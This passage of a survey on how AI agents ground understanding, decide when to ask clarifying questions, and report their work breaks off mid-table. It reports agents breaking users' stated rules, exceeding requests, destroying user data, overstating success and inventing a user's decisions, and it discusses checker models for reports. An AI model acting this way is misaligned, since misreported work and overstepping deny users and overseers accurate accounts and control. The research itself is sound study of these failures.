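| | What is it doing now? | If it starts looking at hotels an hour from the venue, she could redirect it, but only if she can see this. |
| | Did it have side effects? | It might sign her up for an airline's loyalty scheme to get a lower fare. |
| | Did it achieve the goal? | Two booking numbers don't tell her whether the dates and the name on the ticket are right. |
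| Both | How can the user verify its behaviour? | A link to the fare's conditions would let her check a claim about refunds in seconds. |
| | How can it behave consistently? | Next year, the same request might lead it to compare 14 flights or to take the first cheap one. |
| | How much detail should it give? | A list of every flight and hotel would be tiring to read, but showing one of each hides the €310 flight. |
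| | Which past interactions should it consider? | Her seat preference from an earlier trip still applies. The budget from a family holiday doesn't. |

Most of these questions also apply to a chatbot that answers once, since it too can misread a goal or give too much detail. Three arise only because an agent acts before it gives its final answer: what it is about to do, what it is doing now, and what side effects it has had. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that is asked to plan a holiday within a budget and emails the user's boss to ask for a raise. The email serves the goal, but the user would not expect it from the request.

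A long series of steps also makes some of the other questions harder. To judge a literature review, the user may need to know what the agent didn't do. If the review contains nothing by a certain author, perhaps the author wrote nothing relevant, or the agent never searched the right database. Agents are also less consistent over many steps, because each action can change what the agent sees next, so a small early difference can make two runs diverge.

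### Counting signs of understanding

Researchers can't observe common ground directly, so they often count grounding acts, the moves by which speakers test or confirm understanding. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations between people in which one person was an emotional supporter, an English teacher or a persuader. At each of that person's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to identify three grounding acts in the human and GPT-3.5 messages: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments.

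GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain these acts. That figure is the mean of the drops reported for the three acts. The separate rates for each setting imply a mean of about 73%, which is still a large gap. In emotional support, 28% of the human supporters' messages asked a follow-up question, compared with 11% of the model's. In teaching, the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as people did. It never asked a clarifying question in two of the three settings.

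This result comes from a 2023 model doing jobs that consist largely of asking and listening. Changing the prompt can also easily inflate the number of grounding acts. When Shaikh and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to use more of them, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional support messages. That was well above the human rate, and the questions often came at different points in the conversation from those of the human supporters.

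In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, along with conversations in which a person played the assistant. They report that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and 16 times less likely to make follow-up requests.

The first comparison is weaker than it sounds because it is between the models and their users. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%, but people who played assistants also clarified in only 2%. Follow-up requests are stronger evidence that the models differ from human assistants, because users made 15.6 times as many as the models but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants.

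Users also corrected misunderstandings more often with a model (18% of their turns) than with a human assistant (3%). The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. In a chat, this means more reading for the user, but an agent that does the same may edit files or buy things that nobody requested. However, the sets of conversations involved different tasks, which makes direct comparison difficult.

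Shaikh and colleagues also found that misunderstandings tend to cluster. In the ChatGPT logs, the chance that a user's message addressed a misunderstanding was 12% overall and 30% right after another such message. They think early failures compound. But a mixture of easy and hard conversations could produce the same pattern, much as a mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain METR's curve.

### Solving a puzzle together

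The benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues tests whether partners can act together, which counting grounding acts doesn't measure. A Helper sees a target pattern made of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must rebuild the pattern from the Helper's written instructions. Each pair does a practice puzzle and then four more that reuse the same pieces, so the partners can develop names for them and get faster. In half the sessions, the Helper also sees the Worker's board.

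Forty people each worked on puzzles with GPT-4.1, half of them as Helper and half as Worker. Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, as human pairs had done in earlier research. But they didn't get more accurate with practice, and they asked and corrected less when the board was hidden, rather than doing more of both to make up for it. Without the board there was little to reveal an error, and GPT-4.1 tended to accept whatever its partner said.

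In the logs, one person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and in a later puzzle the model placed the same piece unrotated again. Another asked "is that right?" about a placement, and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. People adapted more than the model did. Several started using the model's labels, such as "ID16", while it kept repeating long descriptions.

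The study had only ten people for each combination of role and view, and it used a single model that newer ones have since replaced. It also had no pairs of humans doing the same task by text, so some of the differences from earlier research may come from typing instead of speaking.

A follow-up, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), replayed the recorded instructions to newer models. With the puzzle shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Adding lookalike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the uncertainty that the models reported when prompted, which suggests that they often don't ask about an ambiguity because they don't detect it.

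The researchers then showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and asked how they would respond as the Helper. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What the person saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed about some of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
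| The same, with doubt expressed when the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The model often just repeated the instruction, which sounds like acceptance but gives no evidence of understanding. A precise description of what it had done helped considerably. Adding expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers used the right answers to place them, which a product couldn't do. When the researchers used the model's own uncertainty instead, people rejected more correct moves than with the description alone and accepted nearly as many wrong ones. These people were judging recordings, so their decisions had no consequences. They might pay more or less attention in their own work.

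Dana's agent can easily apply the finding about descriptions by including details she can disagree with, such as "Lands at 15:10, non-refundable". Writing "I found a flight that gets you there by the evening of the 11th" would only repeat her words.

### Seven kinds of mismatch in coding sessions

The largest study of misunderstandings in practical work, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass removed almost half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118, or about four for every five sessions. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

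The researchers sorted the episodes into seven forms. Some episodes have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38% | Marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Added endless scrolling when the developer probably wanted separate pages |
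| Misreported its own work | 23% | Declared a feature complete, after which it failed with a database error |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 12% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the source files |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10% | Changed the format of a presentation when asked why one slide was in landscape |
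| Ran a faulty command | 3% | Used a command separator that the system didn't accept |

Only some of these are failures to understand the request. The misread requests clearly are, and in 44% of them the developer had left out something important. But in the largest group, the developer had stated the rule that the agent broke. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of these episodes to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, but they used this label when no other cause explained the case, so we can learn little from it about why the agent broke the rule. In some cases compaction may have removed the instruction from the context, which a chat log wouldn't necessarily show.

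In most episodes (90.5%), the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent that was supposed to help set up passwordless login made changes that destroyed existing user data, then proposed more changes that would have deleted the user database again. The split between lost effort and minor damage is approximate, because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample. The figures also exclude damage that no developer noticed.

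Repairs are visible in the logs for only 9% of episodes, because developers rarely write to an agent to confirm that something now works. In 91% of these repairs, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3%. The study counts an episode only if the developer objected, so it leaves out most mistakes that the agent fixed before the developer could object, and the 3% doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes.

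Agents that developers ran from a command line, often with broader tasks, drew fewer objections per user message than agents built into a code editor (0.05 compared with 0.13), but a larger share of their episodes involved broken rules (49% compared with 32%). Their damage also more often went beyond the code at hand, for example to the wrong branch of a project or to an outside service. The two groups of developers also used different agents for different work, so greater autonomy may not be the cause of these differences.

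Users raised fewer objections per message between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken rules and misreported work each made up a growing share of those objections, while the share about faulty code fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than it rewards following instructions or reporting honestly. That may be right, but the growing shares don't show that agents break rules more often than they used to, because the overall rate of objections fell.

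These developers can read the agent's changes and run the program, which helps them notice a mismatch. Someone in Dana's position would miss more, and the proportions for travel bookings could be quite different.

### Whether a language model can have common ground

Some researchers doubt that any of this amounts to common ground. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that people rely on overlapping models of the physical, social and mental world when they converse, and that language models have "no stable representation" of such an overlap. He also argues that nobody can form a workable theory of how billions of connection weights produce an answer, so passing a test never guarantees that a language model will get the next case right. He wants conventional software or symbolic AI to hold an explicit model of what the system and its user both understand.

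His argument is a good reason not to expect guarantees from a neural network. It doesn't show that the network lacks a stable representation, because a system can keep track of something in a way that nobody has managed to describe simply. It also doesn't affect common ground in Brennan's sense, which requires the partners to act together successfully, regardless of what goes on inside them.

Even the working sense of understanding requires more than polite phrases. In their benchmark paper, Poelitz and colleagues point out that a model can produce grounding acts, such as repeating its partner's words, without any shared plan or goal. The agent's later actions would be better evidence. One test is whether it sticks to a correction, which GPT-4.1 failed to do when it placed the piece unrotated again. Another is whether it applies an agreement to cases nobody mentioned. If Dana turns down a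 6 a.m. flight because she has to take her son to school, the agent should also avoid a 6 a.m. train.

A harder test is whether the agent notices that its user believes something false. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models directly whether a German party supported a policy, and also asked questions that assumed a false answer, such as whether voters had discovered that the party supported a policy it in fact opposed. A model that answers the direct question correctly but goes along with the false assumption has the fact but fails to use it to correct the user. They found that models had significant difficulty rejecting such false beliefs. Dana would pose the same test if she replied at step 5, "Yes, and I can always cancel the flight." The fare conditions are in the agent's context, so it should correct her before it pays.

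An agent that passed such tests across many kinds of work would have common ground with its users in the working sense. Worden could still object that the memory was in the scaffold, for example in a stored list of the user's rules. To answer him, researchers would have to remove such aids, find a state inside the network that tracks what the user has been told, and show that changing that state changes what the agent explains.

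## When an agent should ask before it acts

Dana didn't say whether an arrival at 22:40 still counts as "the evening of the 11th". The agent could ask her, but her request leaves a dozen other details open too. If she had to settle them all, delegating the booking would save her little work, so the agent has to decide which ones are worth asking about.

### The rule

Research on dialogue treats this as a decision under uncertainty. In its simplest form, the agent should ask if

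q × L > c

where q is the chance that it has misread the request, L is the cost of acting on the misreading, and c is the cost of the question to the user. Suppose a question takes five minutes of Dana's time and a misreading would cost her 60. With a 30% chance of a misreading, going ahead costs her 18 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. With a 5% chance it costs three minutes, so the agent should go ahead. The break-even point is about 8%.

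A 5% chance of a mistake is enough reason for the agent to ask if Dana can't undo the result. If she values her time at €30 an hour, wasting €385 on a flight is equivalent to losing 770 minutes, so a 5% chance of it is an average loss of 38 minutes. But the agent needn't ask about a non-refundable €2 bus ticket, because the possible loss is small.

The rule assumes that the user's answer is correct. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that remember their users' preferences, allows for a chance ε that the answer is wrong. In the terms used here, the agent should then ask only if (q − ε) × L > c. If Dana misunderstands a quarter of the agent's questions, a 30% chance of losing an hour no longer justifies asking.

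An early program that chose between asking and acting was LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook that Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar with a draft appointment. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wants the meeting and another for when the user doesn't. With made-up values, the choice looks like this:

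| Option | Value if the user wants a meeting | Value if not | Best when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 | below 25% |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 25% to 89% |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 | above 89% |

LookOut also avoided some questions by showing the whole week, instead of guessing, when it couldn't tell which day an email referred to.

### What a question is worth

An agent can be very unsure about something that hardly matters. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore measure a question by how much the answer should improve the agent's final decision:

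value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Dana would accept the 22:40 flight, which is €75 cheaper, and that arriving late would otherwise cost her the equivalent of €300. Booking the late flight without asking loses €210 on average. Booking the early one loses only €22.50 on average, and asking her first would avoid that loss. Five minutes of her time is worth €2.50, so the agent should ask. If the late flight were only €5 cheaper, asking would save just €1.50 on average, so the agent should book the early flight without asking. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so a rule to ask whenever it is less than 80% confident would make it ask in both.

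Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the penalty for each question, and an agent doesn't know how much an interruption burdens a real user.

Another approach values a question by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, scores a question by how far the answer moves the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with their own method, REVOIR, which estimates a question's effect on the result. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini,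 the uncertainty-based methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

People follow the rule only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had about 120 people imagine scenes and rate how likely they were to ask a question before acting. In one, a friend told them to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. The ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 with a second cabinet, but no further with a third. More serious mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door, had a smaller effect. A second option also raised the ratings about as much when mistakes were minor as when they were serious, although the rule predicts a clear difference. People in these imagined scenes seem to have asked whenever they were unsure.

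Sometimes the agent can act first and let the user correct it. In *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, an account of dialogue systems built around 2000, Paek and Horvitz (2013) weigh asking now against repairing a misunderstanding later. If Dana's agent shows her the wrong flights, she can correct it with one message. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include such corrections in the calculation behind their method, REVOIR. In tests with a small open model, REVOIR asked fewer questions once the simulated user could correct its answers, while the other methods asked more.

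### How the answer changes over a long run

An early misreading wastes more work because later steps depend on it. Suppose the hour Dana could lose consists of 30 two-minute steps, all based on one reading of her request, and she notices the mistake only at the end. With a 30% chance of a misreading, a question at the start saves 18 minutes on average. After 20 steps, it can save only the remaining ten, or six minutes on average. After 25 steps, it saves three minutes, less than the five minutes lost by asking. At a 5% chance, the question is worth asking only if more than 50 steps depend on the answer. The agent should therefore be more willing to ask which conference Dana means than which seat she wants, because more steps depend on the conference.

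In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 tasks with a detail missing and gave the agent that detail partway through the run, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned…". The agents couldn't ask for it. The table shows how often at least one of three runs succeeded, depending on when the detail arrived. The headings give that point as a percentage of the number of actions the agent usually needs when it has the full request.

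| Tasks | Missing detail | Given at the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks | Goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Short tool tasks | Data source | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Code repair | Goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Code repair | Data source | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Code repair | Rule or limit | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

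In the short tool tasks, which take 6 to 20 actions, supplying a missing goal made little difference after the first action or two. In code repair, supplying it near the end still helped, possibly because a coding agent can rewrite a file. However, the number of actions that the agent wouldn't have taken with the full request rose from 0.7 when the detail came early to 10.4 when it came late.

Gulati and colleagues say in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their code-repair results contradict this. The clearest support in the table is the 25% compared with 33% for data sources in the tool tasks, a difference of about two of 28 combinations of task and model. Agents that got the detail early sometimes did better than agents that had it from the start, so differences of 10 or 15 points can be noise.

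### Whether agents ask

Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions in 300 runs of simulated office tasks, all with incomplete requests. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a run, and Claude asked its first 50% of the way through.

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. That label is hard to justify because every request lacked some detail, although agents can complete some of the tasks without it. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its runs and Claude in 11%. The researchers suggest that Claude may have asked better questions, but they also describe GPT-5.2's questions as specific and Claude's as broad. Both models failed so often that their runs provide little evidence of how useful their questions were.

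Software tasks allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can remove details from a complete request and check the result with the original automatic tests. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) does this with a well-known set of real software problems, and scores separately whether a model notices the gap, asks a useful question and uses the answer. Models struggled to tell incomplete requests from complete ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 700 incomplete software tasks to estimate which kinds of missing detail affect success most.

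Agents tend to guess in other kinds of work, too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises two earlier tests. In one, ten language models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as the dialogue got longer. In the other, agents given incomplete requests tended to invent the missing inputs for their tools. For example, an AI agent booking a flight might make up a passenger's date of birth.

*AgentAbstain* pairs each incomplete request with a version of the task in which the agent should act. Without the second version, an agent could get full marks by always asking.

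### Why they ask too little or too late

A common explanation for why models ask too few questions is that training rewards an immediate, complete answer, whereas a question helps only later in the conversation. Researchers have trained models to ask more, which shows that training affects the behaviour, but not that ordinary training caused the problem. To test that, someone would have to train two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in whether they count later turns.

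The *Ambig-SWE* result is more direct evidence that models judge their own uncertainty badly. So is Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, where lookalike pieces led to many more errors but hardly any more reported doubt. More reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, it asked very few questions at any level above "low", and they saw similar trends in other reasoning models. They think the extra reasoning goes into composing a better answer rather than considering whether to ask, though they didn't test this separately.

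Models can often list the possible meanings of a request when made to. REVOIR has the model propose several readings of a request, predict how the user would answer a question under each reading, and estimate how much that answer would improve its response. This produced more correct answers than letting the same underlying model decide for itself whether to ask. Part of the failure therefore comes from how models use what they can already work out.

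Some ambiguities appear only after work begins. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount". The request looks complete until the model opens the table and finds figures for both 2018 and 2019. This could explain some of the late questions in Gulati and colleagues' runs, where 72% of first questions came between a quarter and half of the way through. But the researchers had removed the details before the runs started and didn't record when each gap became visible, so the agents may have been slow to notice.

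### What questions do to the user

A good question can also make the user less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people each use a chat assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. Each task had three fixed requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's reply followed their answers. The other half got a reply straight away. Every participant received one correct reply and two that each broke one requirement.

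| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions accepted more replies, both correct and faulty. The gap in acceptance between the two stayed about the same (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so they were no worse at telling correct replies from faulty ones. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because without questions the assistant picked the preferences at random, and participants asked for a different option more often (in 19% of cases, compared with 11% with questions).

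More worryingly, people accepted 60% of the faulty replies when the assistant had asked about the part of the plan that contained the mistake, compared with 43% when it had asked only about other parts. They also pointed out the mistake less often (23% compared with 37%). In one task, someone who had chosen to install a smart lock themselves might get an installation plan that missed the one-week deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled, or that people check a reply less carefully when it is tailored to their own choice. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

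The participants were judging prepared replies of about 200 words and had no money at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller when an agent is about to pay for something. In the rule, the effect counts against asking. If a tenth of Dana's plans contained an unrelated mistake that would take her an hour to fix, and a question made her 13 points more likely to miss it, asking would lose her less than a minute more on average. That rarely changes the decision to ask. But after Dana has said which flight she prefers, the agent should check the fare against her other requirements itself, because she is less likely to do so.

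### Comparing the remedies

REVOIR needs no extra training, only more computation before each decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared it with trained models on simulated cooking tasks, in which the user has preferences the agent doesn't know, such as wanting non-dairy milk. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model. A model trained to ask satisfied about 44% of the preferences. REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, roughly as many as an agent that asked all the time, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

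When REVOIR also had examples of users' preferences, the figure rose again, to 59% for users among the examples and 56% for new users. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from knowing what people commonly want rather than from having a particular user's preferences on file. A travel agent with Dana's past bookings might do better, since the cooking agent had no such history. But the travel agent would still have to judge whether an old preference applies to a new trip, and ask her when a mistake would be expensive.

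Other researchers train models with simulated users. CollabLLM (2025) and similar methods reward a reply for the quality of the conversation that follows, so a useful question can score higher than a quick guess. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that such methods typically assume a fixed penalty for each question and a conversation that ends when the assistant commits to an answer. Such training doesn't teach a model that acting first and accepting a correction is sometimes less of a burden than asking. The cooking results favour calculation over training, but they compare REVOIR with only two training methods, neither of them CollabLLM, and the figures for those methods come from an earlier paper.

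An agent can also show the user a plan to edit, as in Magentic-UI (2025), where the two work on the plan together. LookOut's draft appointments were a small version of this, though Horvitz doesn't report how much they helped. Reviewing a plan can settle several doubts at once. Users can also correct assumptions the agent didn't ask about, provided the plan states them. Dana can tell how the agent interpreted "evening" from "find a flight that lands before 20:00 on the 11th", but not from "find a flight". Precise descriptions also helped people catch wrong moves in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle.

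### Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones

Most of these results come from tests in which a language model plays the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check their simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer, and the human judges agreed in 72 of 89 cases (81%). This is reasonable support for using the simulated user to score answers to factual questions.

There is less evidence on how people react to being asked. In Gulati and colleagues' tests, the simulated user always replied with exactly the missing detail. Real users may not know the answer, so *Asking What Matters* considers both whether users can answer a question and whether the answer would help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured the burden of a message by its length and counted short messages as no burden. But even a ten-word question can delay a task for hours if it arrives at midnight and the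 agent waits until morning for a reply. LookOut's designers found that people wanted time to read an email before the program offered help, and more time for longer emails.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants checked the reply differently because the assistant had asked them a question. But a simulated user that compares each reply with a stored list of wishes would catch the missed deadline just as often whether or not the assistant had asked a question. A model trained with such a user could learn to ask questions that make real people less watchful, and its training would not penalize this.

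## How much an agent's report says about its work

Most of what Dana knows about her agent's run comes from the message she gets when it finishes. That message could leave out something she needs, describe something that didn't happen, or use terms she doesn't understand.

### SWE-chat, the source of most of the evidence

The main studies use a collection of real coding sessions that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. Some developers install a tool from the company Entire that records their sessions with coding agents, and publish the records next to their code. The researchers gather these records automatically. The first release, in April 2026, had 5,851 sessions from 205 projects, and by September the collection had almost 18,000 from 707. Each record contains the user's messages, the agent's messages, and the tool calls with their results.

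The developers are early adopters with public projects. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project, and about 69% use Claude Code. Sessions usually don't get published if the developer throws the agent's work away, so the worst runs are probably underrepresented.

Several of the studies below use the same coding data, SWE-chat, so they can't confirm one another independently, and their figures may not hold for agents that book travel or answer customers' questions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 2026) wanted to repeat their analysis outside coding, but one of the two collections they considered held only actions and screen coordinates, with none of the agent's own words.

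### What a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the plan, the log and the final message in sessions from the first release. They used a language model to split each report into separate claims, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions left without a match:

omission = 1 − (actions matched to a claim) / (all actions in the log)

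Across 5,115 sessions, omission averaged 0.906, which means that a report referred to about one action in eleven.

The figure of one in eleven mostly reflects how much shorter reports are than logs, and a summary is supposed to leave things out. Dana's agent made six tool calls and reported only the two payments, so its omission is 0.67, but she loses nothing by not hearing that it opened the conference website. The median coding session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, even a claim like "I ran the tests after every edit", so four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions.

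Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, or how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. The lists had an average F1 of 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of listed actions that are right with the share of real actions that are listed. Length explains much of this low score too, since a perfectly correct list of four actions out of 59 would score only 0.13. They also told the model not to add actions just because a competent agent would plausibly have taken them, so an experienced developer could probably reconstruct more.

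An incomplete report isn't much of a warning sign either. Omissions were only 1.6 percentage points more common in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Drift towards the plan

An agent might describe what it planned to do instead of what it did. To look for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. They then found the longest sequence that two of them have in common, in the same order but possibly with gaps. If "common" stands for the length of that shared sequence, then

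divergence = 1 − common(plan, log) / (length of plan)

drift = [common(report, plan) − common(report, log)] / (length of report)

Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out the whole plan in order and 1 if it carried out none of it. Drift, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call repair, is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

Suppose a coding agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so the divergence is 0.33. If the agent reports that it did all three steps as planned, the report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, and the drift is also 0.33.

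Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, and drift was positive in 39% of sessions. But the further the work had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that agents write abandoned plans back into their reports.

Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan, it also contains everything that the report shares with the plan, so drift can't be positive when divergence is zero. More generally, drift can't exceed divergence times the plan's length divided by the report's length. This limit rises with divergence, which could produce some correlation even if agents' reports were unrelated to their plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't remove the limit. They could test how much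 of the correlation is real by swapping reports at random between sessions and recalculating it.

### Claims that the log doesn't support

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those 162. They counted a claim about the work as unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or didn't support it. To collect the reports, they sampled SWE-chat sessions at random, took one report from each, and kept the 435 that were reports of work. One researcher checked the claims against the records and another verified the results.

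Most individual claims were accurate. Yang and colleagues' published detection rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims they could settle, or one in five, were unfaithful. Unfaithful claims vary greatly in importance, and include both miscounting a to-do list and reporting a security fix as live when it isn't.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research group Transluce reports that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Transluce counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. The two figures are compatible because many reports contain an overstated claim, but few contain one that is severe by this standard.

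To study what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims from the misreported work in Tang and colleagues' study of coding sessions. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but parts of the page still lacked the requested dropdown |
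| Misreported observations | 13% | It reported 14 pending to-do items after adding four to the original six |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12% | It blamed one audio component for silence that other components could have caused |
| Misattributed evidence | 8% | It called a new version healthy on the basis of a check on the old one |

Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the ones users catch. A user soon notices when a feature that should work doesn't, but may never question a wrong explanation of why something failed.

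In one case of overstated success, a user asked an agent to repair a program that kept failing because its database was missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables at startup, then told the user that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent examined the routine and found that the code discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

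The agent had made the edit it described, and a reviewer who compared the report with the log would have found it. But the log contained no evidence that the tables existed. The agent could have obtained that evidence by starting the program and listing the tables, or it could have reported that it had added the calls but not yet tested them. Yang and colleagues found many other cases in which an agent had taken a real action but claimed more than the action showed. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes somewhere other than where the user was waiting for them.

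After a challenge, sorting out the problem took another 4.3 user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time on average. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes. These times exclude the pauses before the user's next message, when the user may have been reading or testing, but they include finishing and repairing the work, some of which would have been necessary even after an honest report.

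### False claims and intent to deceive

None of this shows that agents set out to deceive their users. Yang and colleagues compared agents' claims with records of the work, and those records usually can't show whether an agent had any sign that its claim was false. In the database case, the agent may have inferred that a routine for creating tables would create them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich likewise say that their results don't show intent.

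Even severe cases don't settle whether an agent knows its report is false. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent was supposed to interview the user and record the answers for other agents to follow. When a faulty tool returned sixteen empty replies, the agent invented a choice for each and saved them as the user's decisions. Its reasoning contained the same false statements as its report, so there is no sign that it knew they were false. It later admitted that it had made everything up, but only after the user complained, so the admission doesn't prove that it knew at the time.

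Reasoning in which the agent states that a claim is false before making it would be better evidence. In the first release of SWE-chat, only 11.5% of sessions contained any reasoning, typically about 40 characters at a time. The September release has more, with reasoning from more than 6,600 sessions.

### Can a model check the report?

Both teams tried using a language model to compare claims with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to judge claims that their matching rules couldn't place. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on 56%. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185. The model judged 67% of the claims to be supported and the researchers 36%, so its errors mostly favoured the agent. They therefore didn't use its verdicts to draw conclusions about how many claims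 were unsupported.

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, in which GPT-6 Astra reads the whole report and the records up to that point, using their categories as a guide to what can go wrong. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, the average of its F1 scores for unfaithful claims (89%) and faithful ones (97%). They also gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The table compares all three checkers on the same scales, with unpublished figures calculated from the published ones.

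| Checker | Unfaithful claims caught | Faithful claims wrongly flagged | κ | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
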